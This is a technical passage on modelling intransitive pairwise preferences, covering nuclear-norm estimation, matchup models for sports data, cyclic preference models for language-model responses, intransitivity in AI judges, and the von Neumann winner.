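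Most pairs in the film, Dota and Pokémon data were never compared, so many of the test results probably involve pairs not seen in training. Blade–chest gained 0.07, 0.98 and 3.38 points on these sets, which average about 166, 28 and 125 comparisons per item, respectively. The number of comparisons per item therefore does not explain where the extra dimensions helped.

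## Estimating vector models from sparse data

The blade–chest objective is not concave, and Chen and Joachims gave no bound on the error of their estimates. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Sze Ming Lee and Yunxiao Chen avoid both problems by estimating the log-odds table instead of a vector for each item.

### A limit on the singular values

Lee and Chen limit the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Each plane of a skew-symmetric table contributes its strength $\omega_l$ twice, so the limit is

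$$\lVert M\rVert_* = 2\sum_l \omega_l \le C_n n,$$

where $C_n$ controls how complex the table can be. The running example has one plane of strength 1.46 and therefore a nuclear norm of 2.92.

Limiting the rank would make the problem non-convex, because the average of two one-plane tables usually has two planes. The tables within a nuclear norm limit form a convex set, because the nuclear norm of an average never exceeds the average of the nuclear norms. The log-likelihood is also concave in the entries of $M$, so any local maximum is a global one. Makhijani and Ugander's proof that models with cycles cannot be concave does not apply, because it concerns parameters that belong to items, and here each pair has its own parameter.

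A table with $k$ planes and no log-odds larger than $b$ satisfies the limit if $C_n = b\sqrt{2k}$. Tables with many weak planes can satisfy it too, so the user does not have to fix the number of planes in advance.

The limit still favours tables with few planes. In the previous section's four-item example, D beats A and B 70% of the time each but has never met C. If the other five log-odds are known, the nuclear norm depends on D's chance against C:

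| D's chance against C | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| 41% (one-plane model) | 3.85 |
| 50% | 4.28 |
| 68% (Bradley–Terry) | 5.38 |

The tightest limit that allows the five known values gives the same prediction as the one-plane model. With three items, every table fits in one plane, so assuming low rank does not help predict a missing pair. If A and C had never met in the running example, the method would give them even odds, while Bradley–Terry would give A an 83% chance.

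### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with every log-odds at zero and repeats four steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the expected number of wins under the current table from the observed number. In the running example with 100 meetings per pair, the first differences are 30 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 10 for C over A.
2. Move the log-odds in the direction of these differences. The step length depends on how much the differences changed in the previous round.
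3. If the nuclear norm now exceeds the limit, subtract the same amount from every singular value, replacing negative results with zero, until the sum meets the limit.
4. Search along the line from the old table to the new one for a point that improves the likelihood enough. If there is none, try different step lengths in step 2 and repeat step 3 each time.

The procedure stops when the first three steps return the table they started from. Step 3 keeps the table skew-symmetric because the singular values come in equal pairs. It also produces the predictions for pairs that have never met. These pairs have a difference of zero in step 1, but their log-odds change when step 3 removes weak patterns from the whole table.

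Step 3 is slow because it has to decompose the whole table. In Lee and Chen's simulations with 2,000 items and the sparsest data, an average run took 21 minutes for tables with one plane and 4.7 hours for tables with ten, while fitting the Bradley–Terry model took about a second.

### How fast the error falls

Suppose that each pair can meet up to a fixed number of times and that each possible meeting takes place with probability about $p$. If $p$ is at least of order $\log n/n$, Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability,

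$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\bigl(\hat P_{ij}-P_{ij}\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa\, C_n}{\sqrt{np}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. With fewer comparisons than this, the network of items is likely to split into disconnected parts.

The proof resembles the least-squares argument for SST. The estimate must fit the data at least as well as the true table does. An average squared error of $e$ lowers the expected log-likelihood by at least about $n^2pe$, so the estimate must gain at least that much by fitting the noise. This gain is at most on the order of the noise's largest singular value, about $\sqrt{np}$, times the nuclear norm limit $C_n n$. Dividing this product by $n^2p$ gives the bound on $e$.

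Lee and Chen also prove that no estimator has a worst-case error below a smaller constant times $C_n/\sqrt{np}$, provided that $C_n^2$ is between 12 and a multiple of $n$. The hardest tables have many weak planes. Suppose 10,000 items are divided into 400 types of 25, and every pair of items meets once. For every type and every opponent, a coin flip decides whether the type's members gain or lose 2.5 percentage points against that opponent. Each contest combines two such effects, one from each side. This table satisfies the limit with $C_n = 4$. Each coin flip affects 25 results and shifts their expected number of wins by only 0.6, while chance moves the total by about 2.5. Most of the four million coin flips therefore cannot be determined from the data.

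Under SST the best possible rate is $1/(np)$, up to logarithmic factors. To halve the typical error per entry, an SST estimate that achieves this rate needs four times as many opponents per item, and the nuclear-norm estimate needs 16 times as many.

In return, the nuclear-norm estimate does not require a common order. It covers tables with majority cycles and every SST table with bounded log-odds. The $k$-th singular value of such an SST table is at most of order $n/k$, so a $C_n$ of order $\log n$ is enough. A practical algorithm also reaches the optimal rate, which no known fast method does for SST.

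The slower rate comes from allowing for many weak planes, not from cycles alone. A table with $k$ planes has roughly $2kn$ free parameters, which suggests that an estimator given $k$ could achieve an error of order $k/(np)$.

The average error can be small even when a few pairs have large errors. When the number of planes in a table is known, Lee and Chen add a refinement that keeps only the strongest planes and then re-estimates each item's vector from that item's results. The largest error in any pair is then of order $n^{-1/4}p^{-3/4}$. This guarantee requires $p$ to be at least of order $n^{-1/3}\log n$. Ignoring the constant, that is about 0.6 for 2,000 items, which is denser than most real tournaments.

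A weak plane may not stand out from the noise even when every pair of items has been compared. *Skew-Symmetric Factor Models* (Bykhovskaya, Espana and Fan, 2026) considers complete tables for $n$ items, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, and proves that a plane stands out only if its strength exceeds $\sigma\sqrt n$. If every pair among 1,000 closely matched items is compared once, the plane must shift win probabilities by more than about 2.2 percentage points to stand out.

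A plane above this threshold looks stronger than it is. For a plane at twice the threshold, the observed strength is 25% too high, and the estimated plane is tilted about 30° from the true one. The overestimate shrinks as the plane gets stronger, but step 3 of Lee and Chen's algorithm subtracts the same amount from every plane. A limit tight enough to remove the noise will therefore make the strongest planes look weaker than they are.

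### Simulations, StarCraft II and tennis

Lee and Chen simulated tables with one to ten planes and 500 to 2,000 items. Their estimate had a smaller error than Bradley–Terry in every setting, and its error fell as they added items, while Bradley–Terry's error hardly changed. But the simulations favoured their method. Lee and Chen drew the planes at random, so score differences could account for only about $2/n$ of the squared log-odds, or 0.4% with 500 items. They also set the limit to the true nuclear norm, which is unknown in practice.

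The tests on real data used professional StarCraft II matches and men's professional tennis. The model was fitted to half of the matches, another 20% were used to choose $C_n$ from 20 values between 0.1 and 10, and the model was then refitted to both parts and tested on the remaining 30%.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–2016 | 2000–2018 |
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
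| Chosen $C_n$ | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, nuclear-norm estimate | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The reported log-likelihoods favour the same model in each game, but the totals are too large for the data, so the accuracy figures are a safer guide. A coin-toss forecast has a log-likelihood of −0.69 per match, so any forecast that beats a coin toss would need at least 2.7 million test matches to reach the StarCraft total of −1,897,946. The training set is larger than the test set, but it can contain at most 1.1 million matches because no pair met more than 30 times.

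The 5.3-point gain in StarCraft is larger than most of the gains from vector models in the previous section. Lee and Chen attribute it to the game's wide choice of combat units, which lets players counter particular opponents. However, neither model uses match dates, so changes in players' strength over time could be mistaken for intransitivity, as in the NBA data. Lee and Chen did not test blade–chest on these data, so the results do not show whether the nuclear-norm limit predicts better than fitting vectors.

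One proposed explanation for the tennis result is that professionals have to be good all-round players because opponents quickly exploit any weakness. The small value of $C_n$ may also explain it. A Bradley–Terry table meets the limit only if $C_n$ is at least twice the standard deviation of its scores. With $C_n = 0.43$, a player one standard deviation above average could beat a player one standard deviation below average at most 61% of the time. In StarCraft, the corresponding maximum is 95%. The tennis limit may therefore have shrunk real differences in skill along with the noise.

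### What the 70% figure counts

Lee and Chen report that 70% of StarCraft triples violate stochastic transitivity. Their condition is much broader than a majority cycle. A triple counts if its players can be labelled so that

$$P_{jk} < 1/2 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{ik} \ge P_{ij}.$$

In other words, $k$ usually beats $j$, but $i$ does at least as well against $k$ as against $j$. Apart from ties, this violates SST. The earlier triple with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 would meet this condition, although it has a clear order and satisfies MST.

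In a large table without ties, at most about a quarter of the triples can be majority cycles, so at least 45 of the 70 percentage points must come from triples that have an order.

The total of 1,249,168,756 triples equals the number of ways to choose three of the 1,958 players, so the 70% is a share of all triples in the fitted table. All three players can have played each other in fewer than 1% of them. The figure also ignores the size of each violation, so a fitted 50.2% where SST allows at most 50.1% counts as much as a large reversal. If every log-odds were an independent random number, 75% of triples would violate SST. The better test accuracy is stronger evidence against a single score than the 70% figure.

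### Grouping matchups into a few levels

Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, simplify the table without using planes. They add a matchup term to each score difference:

$$M_{ij} = s_i - s_j + t_{ij}.$$

The matchup terms can take only the values $0, \pm t_1, \ldots, \pm t_K$, and several items can share the same score. The model learns the number of matchup levels $K$ and the number of distinct scores from the data. With $K = 0$ it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

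To separate scores from matchups, Spearing and colleagues choose a reference item and set its matchup terms to zero. With A as the reference, the running example has scores of 0 for A, −1.39 for B and 0.41 for C. The one pair without A then has the entire sum around the cycle as its matchup term, so $t_{BC}$ is 1.99. In general, $t_{ij}$ is the curl of the triangle that $i$ and $j$ form with the reference item. A table that needs one level with one reference can therefore need two with another. To interpret the results, they instead use each pair's difference from a Bradley–Terry fit, which here is 0.77 for A over B and 0.61 for each of the other two pairs.

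The model is fitted by reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples of plausible models by moving items and pairs between levels and by splitting, merging, adding and deleting levels. Predictions from these samples can account for uncertainty about the number of levels.

The model was tested on nine seasons of American League baseball, from 2010 to 2018, with 14 or 15 teams per season. Teams in the same division met about 20 times a season, and other pairs met five to seven times. Each season's games were split at random 100 times into 70% training and 30% test games. The table gives the improvement in log-loss (the average negative log-likelihood per game) over coin-toss forecasts, multiplied by 1,000.

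| Model | Average over seasons | Range across seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Matchup levels | 47 | 34 to 73 |
| Majority vote on attributes (Makhijani and Ugander) | 22 | 9 to 51 |
| Blade–chest | 21 | 9 to 48 |
| Bradley–Terry | 17 | 5 to 46 |

The matchup model had the best average score in every season. In 2018, its prior gave Bradley–Terry a 14% probability, and the data reduced this to nearly zero. The model favoured a single matchup level. One of the largest matchup effects was the advantage of Baltimore, which ranked last, against Tampa Bay, which it beat in 11 of 19 games.

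The size of the improvement should be treated with some caution. Gaining 0.03 per game over Bradley–Terry would require typical matchup effects of about 12 percentage points if games were otherwise close to even. Teams usually play each other several days in a row, so a random split puts games from the same series in both the training and the test data. Temporary differences, such as an injured player, could therefore improve the predictions even without a lasting mismatch in style. The model also leaves out home advantage, although home and away games were fairly balanced.

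Lee and Chen describe the approach as low-rank and include it as a special case of their own, but a table with few levels need not have low rank. In the noisy sorting model, for example, every log-odds has the same magnitude, yet the table has full rank when the number of items is even.

The amount of computation limits the method to small tournaments. The sampler has to assign 91 pairs to levels for 15 teams, but would have to assign 1.9 million for StarCraft's 1,958 players. Lee and Chen call the method impractical for large numbers of players. Sparse data are also a problem, because Spearing and colleagues assume that every pair has met. If two teams have never played each other, the data cannot improve on the prior for their matchup term. This would apply to about 98% of pairs in the StarCraft data.

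## Preference models for language-model responses

The methods so far learn about an item from the results of comparisons that include it. That does not work for language-model responses, because a model can write so many different responses to a prompt that people will have compared almost none of them. A preference model therefore takes the text of a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first response.

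The usual preference model for language-model responses is a reward model, which gives each response a single score. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or an AI model labels the better one in each pair. Developers train a language model to output scores that make these labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. They use the scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Like any single-score model, a reward model cannot represent a cycle.

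### Reading two responses together

A pair model takes the prompt and both responses as input and directly outputs the probability that one response is preferred. Its outputs for different pairs don't have to be consistent with each other, so it can represent any pattern of preferences. But comparing all pairs of $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ runs. For 64 responses that is 2,016 runs, while a reward model needs only 64.

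Pair models are also sensitive to order. Most language models read from left to right, so they process the second response in light of the first but not the reverse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the asymmetry but doubles the computation. For example, if A's chance of being preferred is 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average log-odds is 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% chance.

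### One vector per response

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues needs only one run per response, like a reward model, but can represent cycles. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response. An added layer, the embedding head, turns the model's final internal state into a vector of $2k$ numbers, which gives the response a position in each of $k$ planes.
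2. The model rescales the whole vector to length 1.
3. Another added layer, the scale gate, uses the prompt alone to produce a weight $\lambda_l \ge 0$ for each plane.
4. For any two responses, the model takes the cross product of their positions in each plane and adds up the weighted results.

If $x_{il}$ is response $i$'s position in plane $l$, the log-odds are

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\,(x_{il} \times x_{jl}).$$

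This is a sum of disc games, so with enough planes it can represent any table. Comparing all $K$ responses still takes about $K^2$ cross products, but these require negligible compute compared with running a language model.

With the gate, the same difference between two responses can matter more for some prompts than for others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent aspects such as helpfulness, correctness or style, but nothing in the training assigns them those meanings.

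Rescaling to length 1 keeps every log-odds within the largest weight, which helps stabilise training. With a single plane, it also restricts the model severely, because only the angle of each response can vary. By the law of sines, three responses can then form a cycle only if each log-odds around it is smaller than the sum of the other two. The running example violates this condition, as it did the similar one in Causeur and Husson's model. A one-plane model also cannot match Bradley–Terry exactly, although it comes close if the angles are nearly equal and the weight is very large. Adding a second plane with zero weight removes both limits, because it can hold part of each response's length and so let the length in the first plane vary.

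### Constructed cycles and isolated pairs

Zhang and colleagues first tested GPM on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which, say, A was more honest than B, B more truthful than C, and C more helpful than A. In each pair, they labelled the response that won on the chosen criterion as preferred. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, GPM scored 100%. A Bradley–Terry reward model scored 50% on one and between 61% and 63% on the others.

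A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest possible score on complete cycles is 67%. Three of the four results are close to that limit, though Zhang and colleagues liken the reward model to random guessing. The test also came after 50 passes through the training data and reused prompts from that data with different pairs.

The result shows that GPM can learn cycles. It is not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because these cycles come from changing the criterion from pair to pair. An appendix gives examples meant to show cycles under fixed criteria, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common such cycles are.

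The next test used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model on a similar set of about 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives the average scores at the best vector size each team tried.

| Base model and study | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, original | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
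| 2 billion parameters, retrained | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| 8 billion parameters, original | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| 8 billion parameters, retrained | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

Most of the original 7.4-point gain seems to reflect a weak baseline, since the retrained Bradley–Terry model scored about five points higher than the original one. The original 2B figure also came from a GPM with three planes, the size that scored best of four on the benchmark itself. With one or two planes, GPM scored about 80.4, close to the retrained result.

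Even a reliable gain on RewardBench would not be evidence of intransitivity. Each RewardBench comparison involves a single pair of responses, which cannot form a cycle, and a reward model that scored every better response 1 and every worse one 0 would get every comparison right. GPM's advantage must come from something other than modeling intransitivity, such as the extra outputs, the prompt-dependent weights or easier training.

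The ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues write that rescaling to length 1 consistently helps when the scale gate is present. In their table, it raises the 8B model's score at all four vector sizes but lowers the 2B model's score at three of the four.

### Higher win rates and longer responses

Zhang and colleagues also used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with two self-play methods, SPPO and GPO. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the policy's responses to those of a reference model. Since judges tend to favour longer responses, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table shows the results after three rounds of training, with the Bradley–Terry figure first and the GPM figure second.

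| Preference model and method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 65% |

Across the three rounds, policies trained with GPM had longer responses and a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but a lower length-controlled win rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. But GPM may simply reward length, which would train the policies to write longer responses.

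With a version of GPO that adjusts the policy update for response length, the length-controlled rates after one round were almost identical, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

### Adding a score to the vectors

Because a fixed number of planes cannot always fit both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it, Huang and colleagues proposed a model in May 2026 that adds an ordinary reward, $s_i$, to GPM:

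$$M_{ij} = s_i - s_j + \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\,(x_{il} \times x_{jl}).$$

A single language model with three output layers, all trained together, produces the scores, vectors and weights. The model clips the scores to a fixed range for stability, so a response is guaranteed to beat every response in a cycle only if that range is wide enough for the score difference to outweigh the cyclic term.

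As with multidimensional Elo, the formula separates a ranking from cycles only if the vectors average to zero, here for each prompt. In one trained model with a single plane, the average vector was (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as the individual vectors, so the "cyclic" term probably includes part of the ranking.

Huang and colleagues first tested the combined model on constructed cycles of three responses, plus a fourth response that was better on every criterion. Three of the six comparisons involve this fourth response, and the other three form the cycle. Models first learned to recognise the best response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model completed the first stage faster than a two-plane GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. A one-plane GPM did not learn the cycle.

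They then used RewardBench 2, in which the preference model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy.

| Preference model | 2B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Score plus one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Score plus two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

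GPM alone beat Bradley–Terry in only one of four cases. The best combined model led the other designs by 1.2 points with the 2B base and 0.9 points with the 8B base. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead in the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. But that category has 102 questions, each worth 0.98 points, and the lead is a single question for each base model. The benchmark also cannot test for cycles, because a model that gives each answer a single score could get full marks by scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one.

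The ablations suggest caution about differences of this size. Removing the scale gate, the clipping or the rescaling to length 1 produced 12 variants across the two base models and two vector sizes. Nine scored lower than the full model and three scored higher, with changes from −1.14 to +0.58 points. The highest 8B score, 71.25%, came from a variant without rescaling. The table does not report how much scores vary between training runs, so random differences could account for much of the lead.

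The results of policy training were mixed. After three rounds of SPPO, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

| Preference model used in training | 2B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.08% | 40.56% |
| GPM | 40.25% | 41.14% |
| Score plus cyclic term | 43.00% | 40.62% |

The combined model helped only with the smaller base. Starting with more weight on the score and gradually increasing the weight of the cyclic term raised its results to 44.75% and 41.90%. This time, responses with GPM were only 6% longer than with Bradley–Terry for the 2B base and 2% longer for the 8B base.

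### How often AI judges produce cycles

Whether preference models need to represent cycles depends on how common cycles are in real judgments. As with sports results, noise in single judgments makes cycles look more common than they are. Suppose a judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly and prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. With one judgment per pair, 7.5% of such triples will form a cycle. If both probabilities are 70%, about 15% will.

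Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, can have the same effect. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if A appears before B, B before C, and C before A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate these effects. For each of four sets of three models, they had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare the models' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge was intransitive, first under a broad definition that includes ties and then under a narrower one that counts only majority cycles.

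| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, broad | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, broad | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| One strong, two weaker and close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Two close, one much weaker | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The broad definition treats any probability from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie, and counts a violation if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. A judge with probabilities of 52%, 52% and 54% would commit this violation while following Bradley–Terry almost exactly. Majority cycles occurred on fewer than 3% of instructions in every case.

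A judge can produce few cycles and still be a poor judge. For example, one that always picks the longer response is perfectly transitive. Position bias affected GPT-3.5 Turbo on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging its verdicts over the two response orders left many of them close to even. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as one towards longer responses, determined the preferences that remained.

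For the three closely matched models, GPT-4 Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for every pair on 217 instructions, and only one of these produced a cycle. The other 588 instructions, where order changed at least one verdict, produced 22 cycles. Position bias may not have caused all 22, because order and noise both matter most when two responses are hard to tell apart.

Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that reasoning made pairwise judgments more intransitive, even though it improved accuracy. The same paper tested methods that score each response separately and compare the resulting score distributions. These methods can produce cycles, as Efron's dice do, but they produced far fewer than pairwise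 judging. This suggests that many cycles arise from comparing two responses side by side, rather than from the responses themselves.

Cycles largely disappear when ranking models. After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no majority cycle among 20 models, although one appeared when they used a single judgment per pair in random order. Rankings still depended on which model served as the baseline opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 baselines. Ranking the models by Bradley–Terry scores from all the pairings raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting for length.

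Other studies report higher rates. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an 8B Llama 3 judge had intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases, with the order of the responses varied. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *LFQA-HP-1M* appears to exclude triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons. If so, random verdicts would give a rate of at least a third, rather than the usual quarter. Noisy but transitive judging could produce all of these rates, and none of the judges is a current frontier model.

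### Repeated choices and human labels

Repeated judgments of the same pairs make it possible to rule out noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items, using four prompt wordings, both orders and random labels. The items were jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities to compare by population and isotopes to compare by half-life, so the results may not apply to judgments of model responses.

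The violations of SST were larger than an additive model with a flexible curve would produce, even when the wording and order were fixed. Some were majority cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. SST violations alone do not show this, because the moderate utility model can violate SST with a single order. Their stronger evidence is that a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than one ranking did. The rankings need not represent different values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the rankings put Denver third in population among the 50 cities and the one with the most weight put it 41st, which looks like inconsistent knowledge.

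These rates all concern AI judges and may not apply to human annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, but its method corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. *ELSPR* (2025) likewise treats non-transitive preferences as a flaw to remove from the data used to train AI judges. Such cleaning can remove real cycles along with mistakes, so the resulting datasets are unsuitable for measuring how common cycles are.

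To find cycles in a person's preferences, researchers would need the same person to compare at least three responses to one prompt, with several judgments per pair. If different people supply one label per pair, a cycle could come from errors, disagreement between people or one person's cyclic preferences. More labels would reduce the effect of errors but could not distinguish between the other two causes.

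## The von Neumann winner

If no item beats all the others, every item loses to or ties with at least one other. In the running example, A wins only 40% of the time against C, B only 20% against A, and C only 45% against B. Choosing at random can do better. The von Neumann winner is a lottery that chooses item $i$ with probability $w_i$, where $w_i \ge 0$ and the weights sum to 1, and that wins at least half the time on average against any item.

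### Why such a lottery exists

Suppose two players each name an item without seeing the other's choice. If the first names $i$ and the second names $j$, the second pays the first the margin $A_{ij}$. One player's gain is the other's loss, and because $A_{ij} = -A_{ji}$, the game treats both players alike. If the first player draws from a lottery $w$ and the second from a lottery $u$, the first player's average gain is

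$$V(w,u) = \sum_{i,j} w_i A_{ij} u_j.$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in any finite game of this kind, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold the first:

$$\max_w \min_u V(w,u) = \min_u \max_w V(w,u).$$

Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, completes the proof in one step. Swapping the players gives $V(w,u) = -V(u,w)$, so the right-hand side equals $-\max_u \min_w V(u,w)$. That is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so both sides must be zero. Some lottery $w$ therefore satisfies

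$$\sum_i w_i A_{ij} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every item } j.$$

Adding 1/2 to the margin gives the probability of winning, so $w$ wins at least half the time against each item. The same holds against any lottery, since the probability of beating a lottery is a weighted average of the probabilities of beating its items. The proof requires no assumption about transitivity.

### The running example

In a three-item cycle, all three items need some weight. If we left one out, the stronger of the other two would get all the weight and then lose to the missing item.

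Any item with positive weight must also tie with the lottery, because a lottery's average margin against itself is zero and a von Neumann winner's margin against any item is never negative. Against A, the lottery gains 0.10 when it draws C and loses 0.30 when it draws B, so $0.10\,w_C = 0.30\,w_B$. Against B, it gains 0.30 with A and loses 0.05 with C, so $0.30\,w_A = 0.05\,w_C$. The weights are therefore 1/9 on A, 2/9 on B and 6/9 on C.

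| Item | Weight | Lottery's chance against it | Item's Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9 | (1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.60)/9 = 0.50 | 1.20 |
| B | 2/9 | (1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.50 + 6 × 0.45)/9 = 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 6/9 | (1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.55 + 6 × 0.50)/9 = 0.50 | 1.05 |

The weights are in the ratio 0.05 : 0.10 : 0.30, so each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by a large margin, so an opponent would gain by choosing A unless the lottery put a large weight on C, which beats A. B's margin over C is small, so a small weight on A is enough to prevent an opponent from gaining by choosing B.

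A has the highest Borda score but the lowest weight in the von Neumann winner, because the two methods are based on different opponents. A's Borda score is high because A wins 60% of the time against an opponent drawn at random from the other two items. The von Neumann winner guards against the worst opponent, and an opponent who knew that we would choose A could choose C, which beats A.

### Properties

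If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gives it all the weight. Any lottery that gave some weight to other items would lose on average to the Condorcet winner, which beats each of them and ties with itself.

Adding an exact copy of an item affects only how the original and the copy share their weight. However they share it, the lottery's margin against every item stays the same. Borda scores lack this property. With three copies of A in the running example, each copy scores 2.20 and C scores 2.25, so C takes first place. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, consider robustness to copies important in machine learning, where a large collection of decision rules may contain many that behave identically.

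The lottery gives no weight to items outside the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. Suppose $w$ gave weight to some outside items. An opponent could copy $w$ but redraw whenever it produced an outside item. When both players draw from inside the set, they are even on average, and when $w$ draws an outside item, the opponent wins more than half the time. So $w$ would lose overall. (If $w$ had no weight inside the set, any member of the set would beat it.)

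For generic margins, meaning all but a vanishingly small set of tables, there is only one von Neumann winner. Suppose $w$ and $u$ both qualify. Their average also qualifies, so it ties with every item that either lottery uses. Neither lottery can have a negative margin against any of these items, so both must tie with all of them. Both lotteries' weights therefore solve the same linear equations, one for each item in use. Because the margins are skew-symmetric, these equations generically have one solution up to scale if the number of items is odd, and only the zero solution if it is even. The two lotteries must therefore be the same, and they use an odd number of items.

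The von Neumann winner can fail to be unique when two items tie. If C beat A exactly half the time in the running example, any mixture of A and C with at least 1/7 on A would be a von Neumann winner. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) proves that the solution is unique if all payoffs between different items are odd integers. This covers any election in which an odd number of voters rank all the candidates without ties, because the difference between any two candidates' vote counts is then always odd.

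### Computing the lottery

When the margins are known, a linear program finds the lottery:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i A_{ij} \ge v \text{ for every } j, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0.$$

The best $v$ is always zero, and standard software solves the program in polynomial time.

The multiplicative-weights method needs no such solver. It starts with equal weights and in each round increases the weight of items that do well against the current lottery:

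$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i \exp\bigl(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} w_j\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k \exp\bigl(\eta \sum_j A_{kj} w_j\bigr)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. In the running example, A gains weight at first because of its high Borda score. C then gains because it beats A, and B gains because it beats C. The weights keep circling, but their average over all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner.

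The reason is a standard guarantee that, over $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, this method's total payoff is at most $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$ below the best single item's. Here the total payoff is zero because the lottery plays against itself in each round. No item can therefore beat the averaged lottery by a margin of more than $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. For 1,000 items, about 35,000 rounds reduce this bound to one percentage point.

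If the margins are unknown, they have to be learned from contests. Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a learning algorithm, which choose items to compete against each other and learn only from the results. In their main application, a search engine shows a user a mixture of two rankings of web pages and records which one the user prefers. The best ranking depends on the query, so they treat each rule for turning queries into rankings as an item. The time and memory needed grow in proportion to the number of rules, which is impractical for large collections. Two other algorithms in the paper use an ordinary classification method, so the time and memory they need grow only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

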